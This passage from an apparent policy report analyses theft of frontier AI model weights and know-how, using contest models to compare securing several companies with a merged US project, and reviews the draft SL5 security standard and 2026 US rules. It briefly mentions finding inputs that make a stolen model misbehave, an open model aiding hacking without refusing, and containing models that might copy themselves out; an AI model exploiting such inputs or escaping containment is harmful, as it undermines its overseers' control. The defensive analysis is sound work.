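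China can't easily make up the shortage itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could stay around 1% through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory. Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, the Council on Foreign Relations put the share at 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If its chips ran models as well as H100s do, it could hold about 5,000 copies of the stolen model.

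American export policy therefore affects how much harm a theft would do. By early March 2026, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips for Chinese customers and had reportedly paused production while waiting for Beijing to approve imports, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight can hold the one-terabyte model, and that batch could run about 31,000 copies. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China.

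### How much time a theft saves

Chinese developers would probably soon reach a stolen model's level on their own. According to Epoch AI, their best models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. On hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

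Other measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models disagree. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from China's Moonshot, far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, although it was the best open-weight model at this task. Both results could be right if Chinese models have nearly caught up on ordinary tasks but are further behind on the hardest ones. An intelligence service would care most about the hardest tasks, so an average lag may understate what it would gain from a stolen model.

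Lags based on release dates can also understate the time saved. If a company finished a model three months before releasing it, a thief inside its network could save ten months instead of seven.

### How a stolen copy loses value

Suppose China steals the best American model on the day it comes out, when China's own best model is seven months behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Seven months of progress is therefore about 8.2 points (14 × 7 ÷ 12). If both countries keep improving at that rate, the stolen copy compares with newer models as follows.

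| Months after the theft | Points behind the best US model | Points ahead of China's own best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 0 |

After seven months China has an equally good model of its own, and the stolen copy no longer adds anything. (The conversion from months to points is rough. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four months on average in 2026, but by eight points.)

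Not all of the harm fades this quickly. If the thief used the model to break into power companies, the thief may still be inside their networks a year later. A model also keeps its dangerous abilities when better models appear, so one that could help make a biological weapon in January still could in August. Defenders can prepare for these abilities, but a theft leaves them almost no time to do so. Even without a theft, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare as the lag of open models shrinks, according to The Decoder.

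The theft does more lasting damage if the model can speed up AI research. Suppose it makes research 1.5 times as fast (another invented figure). If only the US has it, the best American score rises by 21 points a year while China's rises by 14, and the gap grows from about eight points to 15 within a year. If China steals the model and gets the same benefit, the gap stays at about eight. A year after the theft, China is seven points closer to the US than it would otherwise have been, whereas in the earlier example the theft would have made no difference by then.

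China might not get the same benefit, because research also needs chips for experiments. If its research became only 1.2 times as fast, the gap after a year would be about 12 points. American developers would also move on to models that helped them even more, while China would have to train a better assistant itself or steal another. So the most damaging time for a model to be stolen may be just as it becomes able to do most AI research, especially if the thief has enough chips to use it for that research.

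### Stealing the know-how instead

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights only let a thief use one model, while algorithmic insights provide the capacity to build frontier AI. Their example is the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rival that had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

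From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Methods seven months more advanced would therefore cut the computing power needed by almost half. For China, that would be like having nearly twice as many chips for training. This probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that Chinese developers are as far behind in methods as in finished models. Part of their lag in models must come from having fewer chips.

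Know-how is also harder to protect than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that its methods are in code, design documents, messages, slides and the memories of its staff. A limit on outgoing data that slowed the theft of weights wouldn't stop someone from sending a paragraph that describes a method. Even very valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Experts at a RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism behind nearly all modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

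The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, including six that RAND hadn't listed for weights, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing an employee into conversation. The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly exploit former employees.

RAND's main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments. In its example, a company has a secret training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of RAND's five levels of protection for insights, someone with access writes her a summary that leaves the recipe out, and the system records the transfer. At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people supervise the delivery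 of the summary on a physical device. To learn everything, a foreign service would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each one.

Separate companies already work a little like compartments, though not by design. If three companies each have ten valuable techniques, four known to all three and six unique to each company, they have 22 in total. An insider with full access could reveal ten techniques at one company, or all 22 at a merged project. If techniques were split equally among four compartments, with each insider confined to one, an insider could reveal two or three at a single company, or five or six at the merged project. In this example, merging roughly doubles what one person can reveal when compartments are equally strict.

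A merged project could make up for this by limiting more strictly what information each researcher can access. But one reason to merge is to let researchers combine what the companies know, and RAND considers strict separation particularly hard in AI research because researchers often need to combine knowledge. If the project relied more on sharing to get ahead of China, each spy inside it could learn more.

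A merger would stop American companies from hiring each other's staff, which is one way know-how spreads now. It might also create a lot of former employees at once, because some researchers wouldn't want to work for the government and many who aren't US citizens might fail to get clearance. Any of them could take what they know abroad.

### What a merger adds to the loss

If a merger speeds up American development, a stolen model would help China more. Suppose the merger extends the US lead from seven months to 15. A stolen model would then start about 17.5 points ahead of China's own best model instead of 8.2, and it would stay ahead for 15 months instead of seven. Because both the size and the duration of the advantage grow with the lead, the total advantage, added up month by month, grows with the square of the lead. In this case it would be (15 ÷ 7)², or about 4.6 times as large. If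 bureaucracy slowed the project down instead, a theft would do less damage by the same calculation.

A merger also removes the second Western developer. If China steals the leading company's weights and methods today, another American company may still have techniques that China hasn't seen, and could use them to get ahead again. If there were only one project, a thief with good access to it might get all the weights and methods.

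Depending on one model creates a further weakness. A thief can test its copy in private until it finds inputs that make the model misbehave, then use those inputs against anyone who relies on the original. If the army, government departments and most businesses all used the single project's model, they would have no equally good American alternative to switch to.

On the other hand, centralising would leave fewer models to steal, but this makes little difference to the harm once a thief has the best one. If three companies' models are about equally good, a thief that has one gains little from the other two, because it can use all its chips to run the best. It gains more from stealing all three companies' know-how, because it can combine their techniques. Having several developers therefore limits how much know-how China gets from any one theft, but China can still collect the rest through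 further thefts.

### China and everyone else

Nearly all of this harm comes from China, a rival with the chips and researchers to turn a stolen model into a national advantage. The damage to the US is greatest when the American lead is large. A terrorist group or a small state does a different kind of harm, because it needs only a model with a dangerous capability and doesn't have to catch up with anyone.

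A shortage of chips is a weak defence against this. Running one copy of the one-terabyte model takes about 16 H100s, which would cost $48 an hour at an assumed rent of $3 an hour each. A group wouldn't need a national stock of computing power, though it might still lack the skill to use the model's output, or the cloud provider might catch it.

Forethought argues that centralising would do more to limit proliferation than to stop China. Whether that is right depends partly on which thieves current defences already stop. RAND groups well-resourced terrorist organisations with crime syndicates, and SL3 should stop most of them. If OpenAI and Anthropic are already at about SL3, stronger security would mainly keep out states that can run a serious operation but not one on China's scale. The gain against terrorists would be larger if a merger also shut down companies that had dangerous models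 and much weaker security.

Weaker actors can also skip theft and download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the frontier. In the British and American tests, one such model, Kimi K3, helped with hacking without refusing. For many purposes, then, preventing theft delays their access to an ability by a few months. The delay would be longer for abilities where open models are far behind, such as the hardest hacking tasks. It would also grow if governments stopped developers from openly releasing their most dangerous models, which Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for. Forethought's argument would be stronger under such restrictions.

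Forethought's distinction between China and other thieves is also less clear than it looks, because one thief can pass a stolen model to another. A criminal group that stole weights from a poorly defended company might have too few chips to make much use of them, and might sell them to China instead. Keeping criminals out would then also make it harder for China to get the weights.

The weights could also spread from China, even though its government would have good reason to guard them. The NSA had good reason to guard its hacking tools, and North Korea and Russia still ended up using one of them. If a merger kept out every thief except China, the weights could still reach other states and criminals through a leak or theft there that American security could not prevent.

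## How do attack cost, motive and damage combine?

A merger could make the weights harder to steal, more tempting to steal and more harmful to lose. Whether it would reduce the risk depends on the relative sizes of these changes, which the simple mathematical model below illustrates. The model is original to this report but uses standard tools from the economics of conflict. Its numbers are invented, so the sizes of the results matter less than how they change with the inputs.

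### A thief who decides how hard to try

Suppose a thief spends an amount of effort *e* on stealing the weights, where effort covers money, skilled people's time and the risk of exposure. The developer has security *S*, measured in the same units. The thief succeeds with probability

*e* ÷ (*e* + *S*)

The theft can be modelled as a lottery in which the thief holds *e* tickets, representing effort, and the developer holds *S*, representing security. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If effort equals security, the thief has a 50% chance of success. Doubling the effort raises the chance to 67%, and doubling it again raises it to 80%, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

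The value of the weights to the thief, *V*, is the most effort it would spend to steal them if success were certain. *V* therefore depends on the thief's motive as well as on how useful the weights are. A merger that alarmed China would raise *V* even if the model were no better.

On average, the thief gains *V* × *e* ÷ (*e* + *S*) and pays *e*. One more unit of effort adds *VS* ÷ (*e* + *S*)² to the expected gain and costs 1, so the thief should keep adding effort until the two are equal:

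*VS* ÷ (*e* + *S*)² = 1, which gives *e* = √(*VS*) − *S*

Putting this effort back into the first formula gives the chance of theft:

1 − √(*S* ÷ *V*)

With security *S* = 1 and a prize *V* = 4, the thief spends 1 unit and has a 50% chance of success. If security and the prize both double, the thief spends twice as much and still has a 50% chance, because the chance depends only on the ratio between them. A target therefore becomes safer only if its security grows by a larger factor than the prize. If *S* is at least as large as *V*, the thief doesn't try.

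### Three companies against one project

If several companies hold frontier models, a thief needs to beat only one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described the defender's side of this problem, distinguishing cases in which the smallest contribution decides the outcome from cases in which the largest does. In the usual example of the first, a ring of dikes protects an island, and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, added an attacker who needs to win on only one front while the defender has to hold them all. They found that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if it has the advantage on each.

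Suppose there are *n* companies with equally good models, each with security *S*, and a second copy is worth nothing to a thief who already has one. Because returns diminish, the thief does best by spending the same effort *e* on each company. All *n* hold out with probability [*S* ÷ (*e* + *S*)]ⁿ. The thief again adds effort until the last unit only just pays for itself, and the chance of at least one theft comes to

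1 − (*S* ÷ *V*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* + 1))

With three companies, *S* = 1 and *V* = 4, the thief has a 29% chance of stealing each company's weights and a 64.6% chance of stealing at least one set. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Security | Prize | Thief's total effort | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 1 each | 4 | 1.24 | 64.6% |
| One project with pooled security | 3 | 4 | 0.46 | 13.4% |
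| One project with pooled security | 3 | 12 | 3.00 | 50% |
| One project with pooled security | 3 | 24 | 5.49 | 64.6% |
| One project with no gain in security | 1 | 8 | 1.83 | 64.6% |
| Three better-protected companies | 3 each | 4 | 0.67 | 19.4% |

If the merger pools the companies' security and the prize stays the same, the chance of theft falls from 64.6% to 13.4%. If the prize triples, the thief spends more than six times as much effort and the chance rises to 50%, which is still lower than with three companies. The merger stops helping only when the prize reaches 24, six times its original value. Part of that margin comes from having one target instead of three. Even without any gain in security, the prize could double from 4 to 8 before theft became as likely as it was with three companies. Tripling security raises that limit from 8 to 24.

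Three companies that each raise their security to 3 do nearly as well as the merged project, at 19.4%. Together they need nine units of security, compared with three for the merged project, although some spending can protect all of them at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, treats border defence, intelligence and counterterrorism as measures that protect every site if they work.

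Raising the security of only one company does much less. If one company's security goes from 1 to 3 and the other two stay at 1, the thief ignores the first and spends about 40% more effort on each of the others. The overall chance of theft falls only from 64.6% to 60.3%, and the two weaker companies are worse off. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) also found that protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely, in a model where the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

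### Adding the damage

Expected damage is the chance of theft multiplied by the harm a theft does. If a theft from one of the three companies does 1 unit of harm, their expected damage is 0.65. If a theft from the single project does three times as much harm, and the prize has tripled to 12, theft is less likely than with three companies (50% against 64.6%), but expected damage is more than twice as high, at 1.5. To bring that down to 0.65, the project would need security of about 7.4 instead of 3.

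At this prize, the single project has higher expected damage if a theft from it does more than about 1.3 times as much harm. If the prize stayed at 4, that threshold would be almost five times as much harm.

The prize and the damage will often grow together, because a model that gives China a larger advantage also does more harm to the US. If both grow by the same factor, the pooled project has higher expected damage once that factor passes about 1.8, even though theft doesn't become more likely until the prize has grown sixfold. Estimates of the chance of theft alone can therefore make a merger look much safer than it is. However, the motive would rise much more than the damage if a merger made China more suspicious without producing a better model.

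### Concentrated attacks and shared flaws

The calculation assumes that the thief attacks all three companies. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested whether people behave this way by having 96 students play as attackers and defenders of four targets and choose how many tokens to spend on each. Under the lottery rule used here, attackers should have attacked all four. More than half the time they attacked at most one, and they attacked all four less than a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that focusing on one target felt natural because one success was enough to win.

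A thief who did this against three companies with *S* = 1 and *V* = 4 would have a 50% chance of success instead of 64.6%. The pooled project would then face the same risk as the three companies at a prize of 12 instead of 24, so to be no worse than them, its security would have to grow by at least as large a factor as the prize. An intelligence service should choose better than a student playing for tokens, but it might still have good reasons to concentrate on one target, such as a shortage of people who can run a long operation.

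A flaw that the companies share has the same effect on the numbers. If the same work gets a thief into all three, the thief faces a single target with *S* = 1 and again has a 50% chance. (The formula for several companies treats their risks as independent.) The break-even prize for the pooled project is therefore probably between three and six times the original.

The result also depends on the lottery rule. Kovenock and colleagues tested a second rule, under which whoever commits more to a target always wins it. In theory the attacker should then choose one target at random, because spreading effort thinly achieves nothing. The students mostly did this. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys a century of work on such contests, known as Colonel Blotto games, and points out that an attacker can exploit a predictable defence. A real theft probably lies between the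 two rules, because more effort helps but luck also matters.

### Defenders who respond

The analysis so far assumes that security stays the same however attractive the weights become. In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker and defender instead choose their effort at the same time. Kovenock and colleagues give the full solution. For a single target, if stealing the weights is worth *V* to the attacker and keeping them safe is worth *D* to the defender, the chance of theft is *V* ÷ (*V* + *D*).

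With *V* = 4 and *D* = 12, the chance of theft from a single project is 25%. With three targets, the defender spends 3.8 units of effort instead of 2.25, and the chance of losing at least one is still 58%. If the prize for a single project triples to 12, its risk rises to 50%. If the damage triples too, the defender has more reason to spend, and the risk falls back to 25%. A government that understood the stakes could therefore cancel the whole increase in the chance of theft, but a theft would still do three times the damage, so expected damage would be 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the three companies.

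This version assumes that one defender protects all three companies and cares about every loss. In practice, each company weighs its own costs and losses. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian argues that when security depends on the least careful participant, the one with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the level for everyone, and adding participants makes the system less reliable. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, also found that a defender does better by allocating its resources centrally. That favours having one body allocate the security budget, such as a merged project or a government that supervises several companies.

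### When effort is cheap, or limited

An extra operation may cost a leading cyber power little, because it already has the people and tools. AI that does part of a hacker's work would also lower the cost. If each unit of effort cost a quarter as much, the thief would behave as if the prize were four times as large. At a prize of 4, the chance of theft from at least one of three companies would rise from 64.6% to 87.5%, and the chance of theft from the pooled project would rise from 13.4% to 57%. The merger would still reduce the chance of theft, but it would no longer come close to preventing it.

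Varian reaches a starker result with a different formula, in which the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. If the defender wins, the attacker gives up. Otherwise, the defender has to do all it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

The model gives the opposite result for weaker thieves. A criminal group with a prize of 2 would find it worthwhile to attack the three companies, with a 41% chance of success, but not the pooled project. The model overstates this deterrent effect, since real criminals sometimes try anyway and succeed by luck. Still, the result supports Forethought's view that centralising would do more to limit proliferation than to prevent theft by China.

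Even a rich state has a limited number of skilled people. Suppose the thief already commits everything it has, 1.24 units, to attacking the three companies. A merger that tripled the prize would make it want to commit 3 units, but it would still have only 1.24, so its chance of success against the pooled project would be 29% instead of 50%. If a theft did three times the harm, expected damage would be 0.88, which is less than the 1.5 expected without the limit but more than the 0.65 for three companies. The limit therefore weakens the argument about motive more than the argument about damage.

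### The months of the merger

The prize could grow as soon as the government announced a merger, while better security would take years. If the prize jumped from 4 to 12 and security stayed at 1 for the first year, the chance of theft would be 71%, higher than with the three separate companies. If the merger also temporarily weakened security to 0.5, the chance would be 80%.

Moving to a centralised project could easily increase the risk of theft during the transition. The project would have to move weights between data centres, combine lists of who may use them, and give new contractors access to old buildings. Transfers and logins that would usually look suspicious would be routine for months, so a real intrusion would be harder to spot. Some employees would leave, and someone would have to cancel each one's access to systems that were about to close.

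An intruder who got in during the move might still have access afterwards. Suppose the prize had remained at 4, so that the thief had a 50% chance of success during the move and a 13.4% chance afterwards. If a quarter of successful intruders kept their access, the later risk would be about 24%. Hidden access increases the later risk by the largest proportion when the finished defences are good, because it lets the thief avoid them.

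The project could reduce this risk by finishing and searching the new facilities first and moving its most capable models last. It could also keep the companies' networks separate until then. Both measures would delay the benefits of pooling, and a government that merged its companies to beat China might not want to wait.

### Would safer weights speed up the race?

Better security might also encourage countries to race. The forum post *Hot Take* argues this from two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one first. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to hurry.

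In the contest model, three companies keep their weights to themselves 35% of the time, and the pooled project does so 87% of the time if the prize doesn't grow. If being first is valuable only while nobody else has the model, pooling makes it about 2.4 times as valuable. Pooling also makes coming second worse, because the loser can't count on stealing the winner's model.

The post acknowledges that it is puzzling that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI when states could probably steal models from the leading companies. One likely explanation is that investors lose little from such a theft, because an intelligence service with a stolen model doesn't take the company's customers. A government that wants a military lead loses a great deal if a rival steals its model. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a national project meant to beat China than to companies that want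 to make money.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the threat of attack can stop leading developers from rushing ahead, though better cybersecurity might remove that threat. A formal model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers some support. In the model, three developers compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power each devotes to research. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would slow to that pace voluntarily, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added.

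Constant theft in every direction would have a similar effect. But theft by China goes mostly one way and copies models only after the US has trained them, so it would slow the race much less. The 18 months is also an assumption that Gan took from a published scenario. In the same model, adding developers makes each one race harder, so a merger could reduce racing within the US even if better-protected weights increased racing with China.

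Davidson and Hadshar expect that protecting weights better would reduce racing overall. A country that doesn't have to worry about theft has a longer effective lead and more room to slow down. They accept that very easy theft would weaken the American incentive to race, and call the net effect a complicated empirical question. The effect also depends on how large each side thinks the lead is, and those estimates may be wrong.

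An experiment suggests that both effects could happen at once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Making American weights harder to steal might then make the US more careful and China less so. People in a simplified game are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the pattern is plausible. If an accident in either country could harm both, a more careful US wouldn't fully make up for a more reckless China.

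Easy theft is a bad way to slow the race, even if it succeeds. It works only if states expect to steal each other's most dangerous models, and the same weak defences would let other thieves take them too.

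## Could several companies be secured without merging them?

Most of the security argument for a merger would disappear if the US government could protect several companies as well as it could protect one project. An attacker would still have more targets, but in the contest model three well-protected companies were nearly as hard to steal from as a single project. Keeping the companies separate would also give China less reason to think that the US was seeking dominance.

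In the discussion of Forethought's paper, Hadshar estimated that the government could bring two to five projects to SL4, and maybe SL5. She was replying to the commenter who thought the least secure company would set the level for all of them, and she didn't explain her estimate. The paper lists the possibility that the government couldn't secure several projects as one of the main ways its conclusions could be wrong. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why it couldn't, but they say they aren't experts.

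### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) now gives a much more detailed account of what companies and the government would have to do. It is a first draft, released in March on behalf of the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. About 100 people now work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this doesn't mean they endorse it.

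The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore covers the measures that take years to prepare and adds them to a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

A developer would do all its work on its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which would contain only the machines that need the weights, for example to train or run the model. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only code that the developer had already tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody could write and try out code there. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, and anything too large for the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions might make it impossible to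 train one model across several sites.

The limit on outgoing data gives some idea of how SL5 would affect productivity. Suppose an enclave runs 1,000 copies of a model, each working on 20 tasks and writing 50 tokens a second on each task, at four bytes per token (all invented figures). They would produce four megabytes a second, 40 times the earlier hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's reasoning and letting out only its answers. If that removed 90% of the text, the rest would still be four times the limit. The developer could raise the limit to 400 kilobytes a second, but a one-terabyte file of weights could then leave in 29 days instead of 116. Or it could do more of the work inside the enclave, where it would have to test and sign more code.

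The buildings would follow the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. The secure areas, called red zones, have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Interlocking doors stop anyone from following an employee in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Because computers give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, the racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts the power of those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

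**Hardware.** In an ordinary server, the main processor can read the memory of the AI chips attached to it, so an intruder who controls the processor may be able to copy the weights. Under SL5, each AI chip would block this access itself, decrypt the weights only internally, encrypt whatever it sent to other chips, and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't meet all of these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory protection still depends on the main processor. Chip designers have to add these features before manufacturing starts, so a developer has to request them years before the chips go on sale.

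**Staff.** The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form, and the developer screens them again every 13 to 18 months. Employees at the third level and above report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only people at the fifth level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two of them must be present. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees. Researchers may face the bigger burden, because every terminal on the isolated network is inside a red zone, and under the draft they would need either the highest clearance or a constant escort.

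**Suppliers.** The developer keeps a list of its suppliers, inspects important hardware for tampering and counterfeits, and makes subcontractors follow the same rules. It also quarantines new training data until it passes screening, because the data could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned.

The draft gives no overall estimate of cost or lost productivity. The nearest available figure is Ladish's guess of about a third of a company's budget. Isolation would also cost a company revenue from customers, but Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less over time. They think the best models will increasingly be valuable for the research they do inside the company, while weaker models could still serve customers from outside the isolated network. If so, isolation would cost a company less revenue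 at about the time theft became most damaging.

### Where the government is needed

Vetting staff is the part of SL5 that companies are least able to do alone, because they can't see intelligence records. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough. They also don't know how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how far companies could monitor employees in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

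The government also controls access to some of the best equipment, since only government bodies and their contractors can get encryption devices with the NSA's highest certification or use a programme of trusted chip manufacturers. It could also inspect the companies' buildings. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify them, but leaves open whether that gives any meaningful assurance.

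The government could give several companies access to its vetting and equipment without merging them, by signing a classified contract with each.

### Costs paid once and costs paid at every site

The cost of protecting several companies depends on how much of the work they can share. Some work has to be done only once, such as inventing a better way to detect poisoned data, writing the standard, drawing up vetting rules, and designing a more secure chip, which benefits every customer of the chipmaker. But each company needs its own security managers and its own team to look for insider threats, and each site needs its own walls, shielding, guards and inspections, whoever owns it.

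The table gives an example with three companies that have four sites each. It assumes that the shareable work costs 10 units, each company's own security organisation costs 3, and each site costs 2. (The units and figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | Shareable work | Security organisations | Sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies that share nothing | 30 | 9 | 24 | 63 |
| Three companies that share what they can | 10 | 9 | 24 | 43 |
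| Merged project that keeps all 12 sites | 10 | 3 | 24 | 37 |
| Merged project that keeps six sites | 10 | 3 | 12 | 25 |

Sharing saves 20 units, and merging then saves only another six unless the project also closes sites. It could close sites only if it needed less space than the companies did, which seems unlikely for a project meant to speed up AI development. With different numbers the merger might save more, but the main point would hold as long as buildings and guards make up much of the cost. Hadshar's estimate looks fairly reasonable in this respect, since securing three projects need not cost three times as much as securing one.

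### Could the government hold every company to the standard?

Finding enough security specialists may be harder than finding the money. Few specialists know what the leading intelligence services can do, and both government and industry want to hire them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews of AI models. He was talking about tests of what models can do, but security audits would need even rarer skills. A merged project could put its best specialists in one team, while three companies would have to divide them or take turns borrowing them from the government.

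Forethought concedes that strict standards might be hard to audit. An inspector can measure the shielding on a rack in an afternoon, but needs much longer to find out whether engineers share passwords or escorts pay attention. A merger wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because a government that ran the project would be inspecting itself, as the CIA was when it lost its hacking tools.

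Commercial pressure is a strong reason to doubt voluntary standards but a much weaker reason to doubt compulsory ones. If every American developer has to meet the same standard, none of them loses ground to another by complying. Forethought thinks companies would work hard to meet it, given how much money they stand to make. They would also lobby to weaken it, and a government worried about China might listen.

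The standard would have to cover every company with a sufficiently capable model, or thieves would target the companies it left out. A company that couldn't afford to comply would have to stop training such models. So a strict standard would reduce the number of developers, perhaps to the two to five that Hadshar thinks the government could protect. That would provide much of the benefit of having fewer targets without the government having to choose a single developer.

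### What US rules cover in late 2026

No public federal rule requires AI developers in general to protect their weights to any particular level. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls on agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out using it to impose licences.

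The best-known agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these four commitments at length. They cover what a model might do, and include a promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", but none mentions weights or theft. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls without checking whether China could copy its models.

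The accord would be a weak safeguard even if it did cover theft. It isn't legally enforceable, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both companies run data centres that other developers use, so an agreement on weight security would need them. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add weight security to the agenda.

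Export controls may already cover some weights. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that a Commerce Department letter in June required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, and calls this the first time the US had applied such controls directly to weights. The report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. Even if the report is right, a licence rule controls where a company sends its weights and does little to stop a spy from taking them.

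S. 5601 is the most relevant of several bills Congress is considering. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies that have Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of weights, update the report every 90 days, and disclose acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill would mainly give the Pentagon information about each company's security. It wouldn't set a minimum standard, though the Pentagon could refuse to buy from a company whose answers worried it.

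Other bills deal with neighbouring problems:

- Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release, so that it could look for dangerous capabilities. If that meant handing over a copy, there would be one more copy to guard.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.
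- A congressman wants to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports. This could help against theft as well, because many of the defences that stop a spy from copying weights would also stop a model from copying itself out.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer chooses its own level of security, so a company could obey the law and stay at SL3.

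That leaves the companies' own promises, of which Anthropic's delay to its next model is the most costly so far. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The government may be doing more than it has announced. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on undisclosed safety measures. On the public record, though, the US is a long way from providing or requiring the kind of protection Hadshar had in mind.

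### Rival companies in shared buildings

The government could build a few highly secure data centres and rent space in them to competing companies. Each company would keep its own staff, weights and encryption keys, and the government would provide the walls, guards and shielding. This would spread the cost of the most expensive part of SL5 over several companies and give a poorly defended company the same physical security as the leader.

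Suppose each of three companies has a 10% risk of losing its weights through its building and a separate 10% risk of losing them through its staff (invented figures). With separate buildings, there are six independent ways to fail, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With one shared building, there are four, and the chance falls to about 34%. A full merger would also bring it to 34% if the risk from staff depended only on how many people there were, so in this example merging would reduce the risk of theft no more than sharing a building.

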